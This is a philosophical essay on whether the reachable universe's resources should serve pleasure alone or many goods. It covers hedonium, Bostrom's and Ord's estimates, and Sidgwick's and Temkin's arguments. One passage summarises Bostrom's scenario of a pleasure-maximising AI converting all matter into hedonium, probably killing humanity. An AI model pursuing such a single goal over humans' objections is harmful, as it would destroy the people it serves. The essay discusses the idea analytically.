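# One value or many: what the resources of the reachable universe should be used for

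## What is the cosmic endowment, and what do monism and pluralism say about it?

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. If people or their successors settle other stars, and later other galaxies, they will have to decide what to put there. They could use every galaxy to produce as much happiness as its stars can power, in whatever form yields the most. Or they could use the same stars to support civilisations that differ from one another, whose members also find things out, make things and love each other, and accept that the total happiness would be smaller.

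Which plan is better depends on what is good in itself. Philosophers have argued about that since Plato, but the answer has usually made less practical difference than one might expect. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future, explains why. The main theories of a good life currently give similar advice, because money, education and health help people on all of them, and because the other things people value mostly make them happier too. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind could produce happiness without those other things. It might build "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. If knowledge, friendship and beauty matter in themselves, that future would lose almost everything worth having. If only conscious experience matters, the serious mistake would instead be to create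 rich, striving lives with resources that could have run happiness machines.

### How much there is to use

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote of a "common endowment of negentropy", meaning the universe's stock of usable energy and order, which runs down while stars shine on empty space. Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, which contains the Milky Way. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that advanced computers could get 10⁴² operations a second out of each one, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once and the supercluster 10³⁸, so delaying settlement by a century would forgo about 10³⁸ human lives. Bostrom's second estimate counts only biological humans, at ten billion per star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

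The supercluster is a tiny part of what lies within reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculated the outer limit from the standard cosmological model, in which space expands ever faster. Light leaving Earth today can eventually reach only those galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord named the sphere inside that limit the affectable universe. Telescopes can see much further, to 46.4 billion light years, so more than 95 percent of the galaxies in view are already out of reach. Ord multiplied the sphere's volume by a recent estimate of the density of galaxies and got about 17.5 billion of them, which he rounded to 20 billion because the estimate is uncertain. He put the number of stars between 10²¹ and 10²³. Forethought uses 10²², a billion times the number in Bostrom's supercluster.

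These figures are upper limits, and a real civilisation might fall far short of them. Ships that average a tenth of the speed of light would cover a tenth of the distance and so a thousandth of the volume, which contains about 20 million galaxies. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 percent of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either. The cosmological model could also be wrong. If the expansion of space does not keep accelerating, there may be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies. Ord suspects that the usable resources would still be finite, because matter may decay before anyone arrives and other civilisations would have claims of their own.

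About three galaxies become unreachable every year, roughly one part in five billion of the total. Waiting ten million years would lose about 0.2 percent of the endowment, and waiting a billion years about 20 percent. Ord concluded that a year's delay makes up for the loss if it improves what a civilisation does in each galaxy by one part in five billion. Physics alone therefore leaves ample time to work out what would count as an improvement. Any urgency would come from how soon people start settling space. Forethought expects the first wave of settlement to capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available, and thinks AI-driven industrial growth could bring that wave within years or decades.

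### Good in itself

A thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (Heathwood, 2015) gives the example of money, which would not be worth having if it could not get you anything else. You can find intrinsic value by repeatedly asking why something is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), someone says that helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and that meeting their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing has intrinsic value.

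People who disagree about the endowment have different views about which things are good in themselves and which are only means to something else. Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and suffering the only intrinsic evil, might still build libraries and telescopes in a new galaxy. But they would build them only for the resulting pleasure, and would have no reason to keep them once people could have that pleasure without them. Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself would keep the telescopes running even then.

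A whole life can be good for its own sake, and presumably so can a whole civilisation, but Heathwood points out that such a thing may owe its value to the good things inside it. Everyone agrees that many things are useful. Monists and pluralists disagree about which goods are basic, meaning that their value does not come from the value of any smaller part.

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something has intrinsic value by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. In 1912 he compared two worlds, a choice close to the one between the two plans for the galaxies. Hedonists, Moore argued, must prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty. Moore thought this absurd. A determined hedonist will accept it, and the test cannot take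 the argument further because it relies on the judgement in dispute. The test is still useful, because nobody can defend the second world by saying that love makes people happy when the comparison has already counted that happiness.

### How many goods, and are they all experiences?

Value monism is the view that exactly one kind of thing has intrinsic value. Value pluralism is the view that several kinds do and that none reduces to the others. Pluralism in this sense is not a political doctrine about tolerating different ways of life. It also does not imply that all value systems are equally true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) stresses. A pluralist can think that anyone who leaves knowledge off the list of intrinsic values is plainly mistaken.

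Whether every good is an experience is a separate question from whether there is one kind of good or many. Experientialists believe that only conscious states have intrinsic value, but they can disagree about how many kinds of conscious state do. Hedonists are both monists and experientialists, which is probably why people often treat the two questions as one and assume that anyone who rejects hedonism must believe in goods outside the mind. Combining the possible answers to the two questions gives four positions.

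| | Every good is an experience | At least one good is not wholly an experience |
|---|---|---|
| **One kind of good** | Hedonism: pleasure alone | Knowledge alone, as Socrates is made to say at the start of the *Philebus* |
| **Several kinds of good** | Several kinds of experience, for instance pleasure, awe and the feeling of understanding | Ross's list (virtue, knowledge, justice, pleasure) or Moore's (affection, appreciation of beauty, beautiful things) |

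John Stuart Mill may belong in the lower left cell. He held that pleasures of the intellect are worth more than pleasures of the body, whatever the quantity of each. On one reading, this makes them two different goods. On another, the only good is whatever experienced judges prefer, which would make Mill a monist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry cites Richard Kraut and Uriah Kriegel for a more recent version, on which consciousness can be valuable for reasons other than its pleasantness. People who hold such a view about value in general would want the endowment to contain many kinds of feeling. They would not mind whether the accompanying beliefs were true, because a false discovery that felt exactly like a real one would be just as good.

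Knowledge falls on the right of the table for the same reason. Two astronomers can feel equally sure of their theories when only one of them is right, so knowing depends on more than how a mind feels from the inside. But even the purest defender of knowledge, Socrates in Plato's *Philebus* (translated by Harold Fowler in 1925), soon gives up the position. He begins by arguing that wisdom, thought and memory are better than pleasure for every being capable of them, which Heathwood shortens to "knowledge is the good". He asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, to imagine a life of the greatest pleasures with no intellect or memory. Such a person would live like an oyster, not knowing that they were enjoying themselves and unable to recall having done so. Socrates then describes a life of complete knowledge without pleasure or pain. Protarchus wants neither life, and says that everybody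 would choose one that combined pleasure and knowledge. Socrates agrees, so by this point neither speaker thinks that pleasure alone or knowledge alone is the good.

Most philosophers who have written on what has intrinsic value are pluralists. W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, listed four goods: virtue, knowledge, innocent and deserved pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure and pain according to desert. Ross considered adding the enjoyment of beauty but decided it was a blend of pleasure and insight, which the list already covered. A careful pluralist includes only goods that contribute something the others do not. Moore's greatest goods were personal affection and the appreciation of beautiful things, and Moore also gave some value to beautiful things that merely exist. William Frankena's 1973 list is far longer and runs from life, health and truth to adventure, novelty and a good reputation.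 Pleasure, or something close to it, usually appears on such lists, so pluralists and hedonists can agree that a galaxy of bliss contains a great deal of good, while disagreeing about whether it lacks other things of value.

The table lists Moore as a pluralist because he thought that more than one kind of thing is good. Some writers call him a monist, meaning that he believed in a single property, goodness, which all good things share.

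### Wellbeing, and goods that belong to no one

A second way to divide the field starts from people and other sentient beings. Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on how well off individuals are. It is appealing because it is hard to see what could be good about a world that does nobody any good. Its recommendations for the endowment depend on what makes someone well off, and philosophers usually take the three standard answers from Derek Parfit's 1984 classification.

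The first is hedonism about wellbeing, which holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. A welfarist who accepts it is also a hedonist about what makes the universe good.

According to preference satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Somebody who wants to write a great novel wants the novel to exist and be great, and merely feeling that they have written one does not satisfy that desire. So although these theories include only one good, they belong in the upper right of the table, next to knowledge alone. Parfit raised a difficulty that gets worse as technology improves. Suppose a drug gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for itself every morning, and the supply is free and endless. If every satisfied desire adds to wellbeing, taking up the drug is a good way to improve a life. Defenders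 reply that desires about the shape of one's whole life should count for more, and most people would rather not be addicts. That helps with human beings, who already have such desires. It helps less with a civilisation that can design the desires of new minds from scratch, and could fill a galaxy with beings whose deepest lifelong wish is for something trivially easy to supply.

According to objective list theories, several things make a person's life go well whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. Some philosophers prefer a compromise in which knowledge benefits people in its own right, but only when they enjoy or want it.

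Objective list theory and value pluralism overlap but are not the same. Heathwood notes that a list may have only one item, and that a theorist may list many goods but hold that they are all good for a single reason, such as that they develop human nature, which makes the theory monist. Conversely, a welfarist who says that only wellbeing matters is a pluralist if wellbeing is a group of separate goods such as pleasure, health and achievement.

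The main disagreement between pluralism and welfarism is over goods that are not good for anyone. The encyclopedia entry on wellbeing gives the example of a world that contains a single Vermeer painting and no viewers. If the painting's serenity has value there, it is not good *for* the painting, and there is nobody else for it to be good for. Moore went further and doubted that "good for me" means anything beyond "good, and located in my life". Few people accept that, because a life that is good for the person living it seems different from an object that is merely good. For example, a villain's good health is good for the villain, but one can doubt that it makes the world better.

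Equality is another candidate. Egalitarians who think it good in itself value a pattern across many lives, which does not belong to any one of them. Ross's matching of pleasure to desert is similar. Other philosophers value the flourishing of living things that feel nothing. These differences matter a lot in practice for how the endowment should be used. A welfarist with a long objective list wants galaxies full of accomplished and well-informed people, but sees no value in an empty planet, however beautiful. Forethought observes that on certain environmentalist views, widespread settlement might be a catastrophe, and the best use of most of the reachable universe might be as a permanent nature preserve.

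### Does value keep growing with resources?

Bostrom's argument about waste seems at first to be meant for hedonists, or at least for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Every unused star is a loss because it could have supported happy lives. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

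Bostrom says explicitly that the argument works not only for pleasure but also for a broader idea of welfare that includes relationships, noble character, individual expression and the appreciation of beauty. It requires that good lives add up, so that one person's flourishing does not count for less because many others are flourishing, and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. These conditions need not hold for every good. Diversity, for example, might grow more and more slowly as the population rises, but the conclusion still holds as long as "at least some significant component of the good" keeps adding up. The argument also assumes that filling the universe with lives improves it, which a believer in the cosmic nature preserve would reject.

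The important divide for Bostrom's argument is therefore between linear and bounded views. On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, yield twice the value. For example, a hedonist who adds up pleasure across all beings thinks that two equally blissful galaxies are exactly twice as good as one. Forethought calculates that, on a linear view, an ideal society covering the whole Milky Way would achieve one twenty-billionth of the possible value if the other galaxies were put to no especially good use.

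On a bounded view, total value can approach a ceiling but never pass it. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, wonderfully happy and at peace, living in or near a restored natural Earth. Someone might reasonably think that this is most of what one could hope for, and that a billion more such societies would add little. In one of Forethought's illustrations, this utopia has 80 percent of the value of the best achievable future on the bounded views.

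Linear and bounded views differ most on risk. One example is a choice between the common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a near-best future across all the galaxies and otherwise ends in extinction. On the linear view, the gamble is better by an enormous margin. Many people find that fanatical, and Forethought counts this reaction among the main motives for thinking that value has a ceiling.

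The number of goods and their connection with experience don't settle whether value has a ceiling. A hedonist can believe that pleasure has a ceiling, and a pluralist can believe that knowledge, friendship and beauty all keep adding up forever. A pluralist can also believe that beauty levels off after the first thousand galaxies while happiness never does. That pluralist still meets Bostrom's condition and has a reason to want the remaining billions of galaxies.

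## What would a universe optimised for experience alone contain?

Hedonists and pluralists can give much the same practical advice today because pleasure and the other goods usually occur together. This correlation helps a great deal in finding a good outcome, but much less in finding the best possible one.

Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) gives the statistical reason. When two measures are correlated, but not perfectly, whatever scores highest on one rarely scores highest on the other. In one of Lewis's examples, the speed of a baseball pitch as it leaves the hand is a very good guide to its speed over the plate, yet the pitches that leave the hand fastest are not the fastest over the plate. If two measures follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9, something four standard deviations above average on the first will typically be about 3.6 above average on the second.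 But in a population large enough to contain something that far above average on the first measure, something else is probably four standard deviations above average on the second.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, applied this to happiness and then to ethics. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are. Two people with slightly different ideas of happiness can still agree on nearly every comparison they make, such as that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander thinks the same is true of moral theories. They all imply that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they differ wildly once somebody has the power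 to rearrange the universe. Under utilitarianism, the best choice might be to fill it with "rats on heroin", and under a religious morality, it might be endless hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Alexander came to doubt the comparison with correlated measures such as grip and arm strength. The person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, whereas a religious believer would consider a universe of euphoric nerve tissue an abomination rather than second best. Alexander suggested a comparison with railway lines instead, which share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the region. If grip and arm strength are the right comparison, the hedonist's ideal universe is still pretty good by pluralist standards, but if the railway is, that universe may be close to worthless. The railway seems the better guide here, since a civilisation that designs minds could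 give them pleasure without knowledge.

In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey denied that positive emotion and meaning largely go together, even in ordinary life. He argued that the most meaningful lives involve a constant struggle against adversity, so people give up some positive emotion for meaning. He quoted a company founder who described soul-crushing pressure but said that nothing had ever made him feel so passionate, and a war veteran who both hated and loved war. But Guezy also acknowledged that some people find great meaning in things they thoroughly enjoy. He concluded that nobody can survey every way of living, and that people can draw the diagram to fit whichever story they prefer. A few striking cases can't establish a correlation in either direction. If Guzey's first suggestion is right, though, hedonists and pluralists should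 already be giving different advice about careers, and their later divergence would extend that disagreement.

### Why one arrangement would fill everything

Deriving a plan for the galaxies from "only pleasure is good" also requires an assumption about how value adds up. On linear views, Forethought notes, value is separable at large enough scales, meaning that each parcel of resources contributes its own amount of value whatever happens in the others. Any arrangement of matter then has a value-efficiency, which is the amount of value it produces per unit of resources. If one arrangement has a higher value-efficiency than all the others, the best possible future contains as many copies of it as the resources allow.

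Suppose a town of happy people produces 3,000 units of value from 1,000 units of resources, while a small device produces 5 units of value from one unit of resources. A civilisation with a million units of resources could build a thousand towns, worth 3 million, or a million devices, worth 5 million. Any mixture would be worth something in between, because each town uses the resources of a thousand devices and so lowers the total by 2,000. Building two kinds of thing would be justified only if they tied exactly for the most value per unit of resources.

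Forethought leaves open how large the best arrangement would be. It might be a planet whose history lasts for epochs, or a brief and simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The reasoning so far does not depend on hedonism. Pluralists whose goods add up in the same way would also have to repeat their best arrangement, though that arrangement might be an entire civilisation.

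Under hedonism, the repeated unit could be tiny. A moment of pleasure might need nothing else, whereas friendship needs at least two people and some shared history, and a discovery needs someone who was previously ignorant. If pleasures add up, each is worth the same whatever happens in other minds, or in the same mind a minute later. Anyone who wants to avoid the repetition has to deny that value is separable in this way, for instance by holding that variety is valuable in itself, so that the second copy is worth less than the first.

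### Hedonium

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, gave the name "hedonium" to the arrangement a hedonist would favour, computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. He called its counterpart for pain "dolorium". The word "utilitronium" is older. LessWrong's wiki (2010) defined it as fairly uniform matter optimised for maximum utility, so for a machine that values only paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, some writers treat hedonium and utilitronium as synonyms, while others use utilitronium for whatever a utilitarian thinks ultimately valuable, which could be satisfied preferences. LessWrong's entry adds that for more complicated values no uniform kind of matter would be best. That is compatible with the argument from separability, because the thing repeated could be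 a whole civilisation with any amount of internal complexity.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described how an AI with pleasure as its only final goal might make hedonium. It would turn matter into the most efficient possible computers and use them to simulate euphoric minds, leaving out everything the euphoria did not require. It might keep the reward circuitry but drop memory, perception, language and planning. It could simulate the remaining parts only roughly, look up the results of common calculations instead of repeating them, and let many minds share most of their machinery. Simulated human brains would be wasteful by comparison. The result sounds very like the oyster's life in the *Philebus*. In another passage of the book, quoted in Olle Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), Bostrom concludes that the human race would probably die in the conversion.

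A universe optimised for experience alone might also leave out company. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the EA Forum, compares simulated societies with online games, which slow down when too many players gather in one place. If a thousand simulated people all know each other, each needs a mental model of 999 others, which makes 999,000 models. A thousand Robinson Crusoes on separate islands need only represent some trees and rocks. Even if each Crusoe were a little less happy, the same computers could run many more of them. The essay suggests that a designer could also leave out the time leading up to an experience. The designer could simulate the moment when a marriage proposal is accepted and run it in a loop, without ever simulating the relationship that led up to it.

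*Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) describes what enthusiasts call a utilitronium shockwave, in which self-copying probes spread at nearly the speed of light and convert everything they reach. Some of the universe would have to be something other than hedonium, however. Pearce argues that a mind in constant, uniform bliss could not be intelligent, because intelligence depends on reacting differently to good and bad signals. Hedonium could not repair itself or look for its next source of energy. So a hedonist's universe would presumably also contain just enough machines, or minds with some ups and downs, to maintain the rest.

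Shulman asked whether pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure. In humans it may well, since the pain of a deadly injury can be more intense than the pleasure of an orgasm. Shulman attributes this to evolution: an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains from mating once. People who design minds from scratch are under no such pressure. Pleasure and pain seem to place similar demands on memory, reflection and decision-making, so Shulman assumes by default that a joule of energy could produce equal amounts of either. A civilisation would then only need to make moderately more hedonium than dolorium for the total to be good, and all the human and animal life in the galaxy would make a negligible difference to that total.

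A commenter on Shulman's post objected that pleasure might be harder to create and maintain than pain, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to bodily damage and that an artificial mind need not copy the connection. That seems right, but it assumes that pleasure and pain are symmetrical, which some philosophers dispute. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions the Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain is gone. On that view, no pleasure is greater than contentment, so none can match the worst agony, and there seems to be little reason to build hedonium.

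### Measuring the pleasure

Simon Knutsson (2017) accepted that future beings could feel more than humans do, but doubted that Shulman's comparison meant anything yet. Someone could ask whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient and call the units "fearons" and "pridons", but until they know what counts as one of each, they can't say which takes more joules. Knutsson thought units of pleasure and pain had the same problem.

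One academic proposal treats the smallest difference a subject can notice as one unit. This might just about work for moderate human pleasures. But an engineer who took it literally could build a mind that passed through an enormous number of barely noticeable steps. That mind could get a huge score without being in a state anyone would recognise as especially good or bad, and Knutsson suspects many people would feel it had cheated.

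Knutsson also points out that hedonium need not be intense. Hedonistic utilitarians want the largest sum of pleasure, and a large sum can consist of many mild pleasures as easily as a few extreme ones. If a thousand moments of slight contentment add up to the same amount as one moment of ecstasy and take less energy, the optimised universe will contain mild contentment throughout. Most people who describe hedonium assume it is intense, usually without giving a reason.

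Ole Martin Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, offers a partial answer to the problem of units by arguing that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. That would explain how the pleasure of a warm bath and the pain of a toothache can belong on the same scale. An engineer would still need to know how far apart they are on it, and whether anything besides intensity counts. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks, for example, whether the duration of an experience should mean clock time or time as it feels to the subject. A fast computer could fit a year of bliss into an hour if felt time counts, but the extra speed would gain nothing if clock time counts. In that case, designers should look for the way of sustaining one blissful state that uses the fewest resources.

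### Would it feel anything?

Everything so far assumes that a mind missing so much could still enjoy itself. An objection known as hedonium's semantic problem starts with a deliberately crude program that keeps increasing a number labelled "my happiness" and repeating that it has ultimate happiness. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the same output would mean that the program had ultimate suffering, so the label alone can't make it happy. For the program to be happy, its internal states would have to behave so much like happiness, memory and expectation that no other reading of them made sense.

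That requires a complex program. It would have to form many memories, retrieve them and use them. It would also need expectations that sometimes come true and sometimes don't, which is hard to arrange if the same few seconds run identically a trillion times. Once a designer has added all this, the brief moment of bliss that needed little computation has become something like a person with a varied life who happens to be extremely happy.

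Pleasure may not require as much as the objection implies. What makes a state feel good could be separate from what gives a thought its meaning, and a dog can presumably be delighted without having many thoughts about its past. Direct stimulation of a human brain's reward centres might also produce real pleasure with very little else going on, in which case it is unclear why a computer would need more. If pleasure does turn out to require a rich mind, each unit of it would take more resources to produce, but hedonists would still have no reason to value the rest of the mind for its own sake.

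Nobody can test any of this yet. Another EA Forum essay, *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, notes that no one has built hedonium, tried to build it, or even drawn up a plan. Anyone who tried could reproduce the physical features that accompany pleasure in human brains and still not know whether the result felt anything.

### Do copies count?

The plan also assumes that a trillion identical moments of bliss are a trillion times as good as one. Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006) defends this assumption under the name Duplication. The rival view, Unification, holds that two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience. If Unification is true, the second device adds nothing to the first, and even strict hedonists would have to fill the universe with different pleasures.

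Bostrom's main argument against Unification starts from the claim that torturing someone is surely no less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists somewhere else. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably does exist somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure, since all of it would exist anyway. It would also imply that your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that had already occurred in a distant galaxy.

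Bostrom could find only one defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, and a surgeon who swaps them piece by piece until all their matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would not have moved at any step, yet you would end up on the other side. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answered that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever one is yours.

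Duplication still leaves the question of when one experience becomes two, and the answer would affect how to build hedonium. Bostrom imagined splitting a computer that runs a conscious mind by inserting a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through all its wires and components. Each half could then respond to different inputs on its own, and Bostrom argued that there would now be two experiences, even though the same signals flow through the same copper. Doubling each small component and rejoining the outputs would not create a second experience. So a builder would gain nothing by making the wires thicker, but might double the pleasure by splitting every machine down the middle. Letting many minds share machinery could reduce the total pleasure, because minds that share too much may count as one. Bostrom also thought that some intermediate cases, such as those with leaky insulation, would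 contain a fractional number of identical experiences.

Even if engineers solved all these problems, two convinced hedonists could still want different universes. *Hedonium is AI Alignment*, an essay in favour of the project, describes devices that simulate an enlightened monk at peak bliss, and ranks moments by how much you would prefer to live them again. Pearce gives orgasm as the nearest human comparison, and supposes that utilitronium would feel more sublime still. These two hedonists would agree about which everyday experiences are pleasant, but an optimiser has to pick a single best experience, so views that agree about ordinary cases can disagree about extreme ones within hedonism too. If the very best experiences are far better than nearly all others, the hedonist whose choice was rejected might think that most of the endowment had been wasted.

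### The view from inside

Pearce is sympathetic to utilitronium, but admits that it "leaves almost everyone cold". He thinks one reason is that people expect to lose their identity. If you raised someone's everyday level of happiness, most of their memories and values would seem to survive, but if you turned their body into uniformly blissful matter, it would be hard to believe that they were the one enjoying it.

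*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* objects, on grounds unrelated to survival, to filling the universe with the densest possible pleasure. That pleasure might turn out to be a single experience of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, repeated over and over. The essay argues that people who are attracted to the thought of an immense, happy future are picturing happy lives, in which people meet each other, learn skills and make art. Pleasure is a good guide to such lives only as long as whole living creatures are the only things that can feel it.

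A hedonist might answer that consciousness probably requires something like a life, so the butterflies will never be an option. In the essay's analogy, someone who would stop trying to increase GDP once it no longer went with welfare never cared about GDP for its own sake, even if the two never actually separate. Likewise, anyone who would reject the butterflies if they were possible already thinks that something besides pleasure matters. A hedonist could instead say that pleasure counts only when it is part of a life. But then something about lives must make the difference, and that looks like a second good. The restriction might also exclude the pleasures of some animals.

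Other hedonists accept the butterflies and say that people mistakenly picture them from the outside. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has criticised those who sneer at hedonium, asks how it would seem to you if you could experience it. Pearce notes that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lost their sense of identity during it. Shulman adds that nobody has experienced pleasures as intense as hedonium might provide, so intuitions about their value are likely to be inaccurate.

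This is a good reply to anyone who recoils because they imagine twitching rats or slabs of grey matter. It is weaker against the butterfly example, because a critic can accept that every moment feels perfect and still object. A mind without memory or language could not notice that it had no friends, so its bliss is poor evidence that friends don't matter. But the people who call such a universe empty have never felt anything like what it would contain, and Pearce suspects that beings who had felt it would find the best moments of human life indescribably dull.

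## What are the arguments that only conscious states matter?

Hedonists think their arguments are strong enough to override the intuition that a universe of hedonium would be empty. Most of these arguments support experientialism, and hedonists need a further step to show that pleasure is the only conscious state worth having for its own sake.

### Nothing good without consciousness

The classic argument comes from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*. Its steps are roughly these:

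1. Considered only as movements of matter, the bodily processes that keep us alive are neither good nor bad.
2. So if human life is good in itself, its goodness must lie in consciousness.
3. Things outside human life, such as beautiful landscapes, are not good apart from all relation to consciousness either.
4. Some consciousness is painful, and to that extent undesirable.
5. Therefore the ultimate good is desirable consciousness.

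It follows, as Sidgwick saw, that the mere existence of human beings has no value of its own, "even if prolonged to eternity". If all life felt as bad as the worst parts of his own had, he would have thought it bad to preserve any of it. By this standard, a civilisation's value depends only on what its members feel, however long it lasts.

The third step comes from an earlier chapter of Sidgwick's book, where he said that nobody would think it rational to aim at natural beauty that no one could possibly contemplate. Moore quoted this claim in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), to attack it. He thought that aiming at such beauty was rational, and described a beautiful world without observers to make the point.

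The first step has a different problem. Rachels, in *Hedonic Value* (1998), points out that Sidgwick believed minds were not physical. Anyone who thinks they are physical must accept that joy is also a complex movement of particles, so if the argument shows that breathing has no intrinsic value, it seems to show the same about joy. A physicalist can reasonably answer that joy only looks worthless when described as the firing of neurons, but a friendship or a mathematical proof also looks worthless when described as moving particles. The first step therefore can't single out consciousness, and the argument has to depend on the third.

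Even if the third step is right, something can need consciousness to be good without being good only as a conscious state. A book that nobody can ever read may be worthless, but it doesn't follow that all the value of a book lies in how reading it feels. Sidgwick noticed this gap and tried to close it. He considered someone who prefers a painful truth to a comforting fiction. He thought this person's knowledge was neutral when considered only as a passing mental event, apart from the feeling that comes with it and the relation to the facts that makes it knowledge. What the person prefers must then be the relation to the facts, which is not part of the experience.

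His evidence was that if the supposed truth turns out to be false, the person will feel that the choice was a mistake. But if they had only been choosing between two experiences, a later discovery could not have made the choice any worse. The same goes for someone who chooses poverty and freedom over luxurious servitude and later becomes convinced that nobody is free.

This looks like an argument against experientialism, since it shows people caring about something beyond their experiences. Sidgwick admitted that someone could stretch "conscious life" to include these relations and then count truth, freedom and virtue as ends alongside happiness. He rejected the proposal for two main reasons. First, he could justify the importance of these things "in a cool hour" only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. Second, he argued that common sense values them roughly in proportion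 to the pleasure they produce. For example, people respect science most when it proves useful, and both sides of the dispute over vivisection generally argued about its benefits and harms.

Sidgwick's first reason is his own considered judgement, and he conceded that several cultivated people judged otherwise. A pluralist can reflect just as carefully and still think that knowledge matters. His second reason depends on everyday cases, in which pleasure and the other goods usually occur together. A pluralist, who counts happiness among the goods, would also expect people to think most highly of knowledge that makes people happy. These cases can't show what we should think when happiness and knowledge no longer occur together, as in a galaxy of hedonium.

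Sidgwick also tried to explain why so many people dislike hedonism. He thought the word "pleasure" makes them think of coarse pleasures, and that those who aim only at their own happiness tend to fail to achieve it. He also thought people hear "happiness is the only good" as permission to be selfish, when he meant the happiness of every being that can feel, "present and to come". These explanations weaken the objection that hedonism sounds sordid, but they don't answer the objection that someone could be perfectly happy and badly deceived.

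### Better for whom?

A second argument starts from the idea that made welfarism appealing, that nothing about a world could be good unless it were good for someone.

1. One outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone.
2. Nothing can be better for someone unless it makes a difference to their experience.
3. Therefore one outcome can be better than another only if somebody's experience is different.

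The philosopher Larry Temkin, the best-known critic of the first premise, calls it "the Slogan". One of his counterexamples concerns desert. Suppose the most vicious people who ever lived fare at least as well in the afterlife as the saints. Many would think it better if the vicious fared less well, even though nobody would be better off. Equality raises the same difficulty. If inequality is bad in itself, then a world in which everybody is blind is better in one respect than a world in which only some people are. Defenders of the Slogan find that absurd. Temkin accepts it, but denies that anyone should blind people, because equality is not all that matters.

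A hedonist can dismiss both intuitions as confused. Temkin's other main case, which comes from Derek Parfit, is harder to dismiss. In it, a society uses up its resources, and this choice changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. Its descendants have poor lives, but they would never have existed if the society had been more careful. The careless policy therefore isn't worse for any of them, but it is surely still the worse policy.

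Nearly every choice about the cosmic endowment is like this. A galaxy of hedonium would have no inhabitants in common with the varied civilisation that might have settled there instead. If existing can't be better for someone than never existing, the Slogan implies that neither outcome is better, at least as far as their inhabitants are concerned, which hedonists who favour hedonium can't accept.

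They can switch to a looser principle, that an outcome is better if it contains more welfare, whoever has it. Heathwood describes a theory on which this is what "a good state of affairs" means. One motive for the theory is that fewer philosophers doubt the idea of "good for someone" than the idea of "good, full stop". The looser principle gives the right answer in Parfit's case and allows comparisons between galaxies. But it loses some of the original principle's appeal, which came from the thought that an improvement must improve things for somebody.

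The second premise is known as the experience requirement. Suppose your son writes cheerful letters from abroad while he is miserable, and you never find out. According to the requirement, your life is going exactly as well as it would if the letters were true. Many people disagree, so the requirement needs an argument.

Shelly Kagan has suggested that whatever benefits a person must involve that person's intrinsic properties, the ones they have regardless of how things stand elsewhere. Kagan found this overwhelmingly plausible but admitted having no argument for it. The claim is also so close to the conclusion that someone who cares about the son's actual situation is unlikely to accept it. Ben Bramble argues from the premise that events after you die can't make your life go any better or worse. The experience requirement would explain this, because you can't experience those events. But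 a less demanding explanation is that nothing outside your lifetime can directly affect how well your life goes, which leaves open whether your son's misery can affect it while you are alive.

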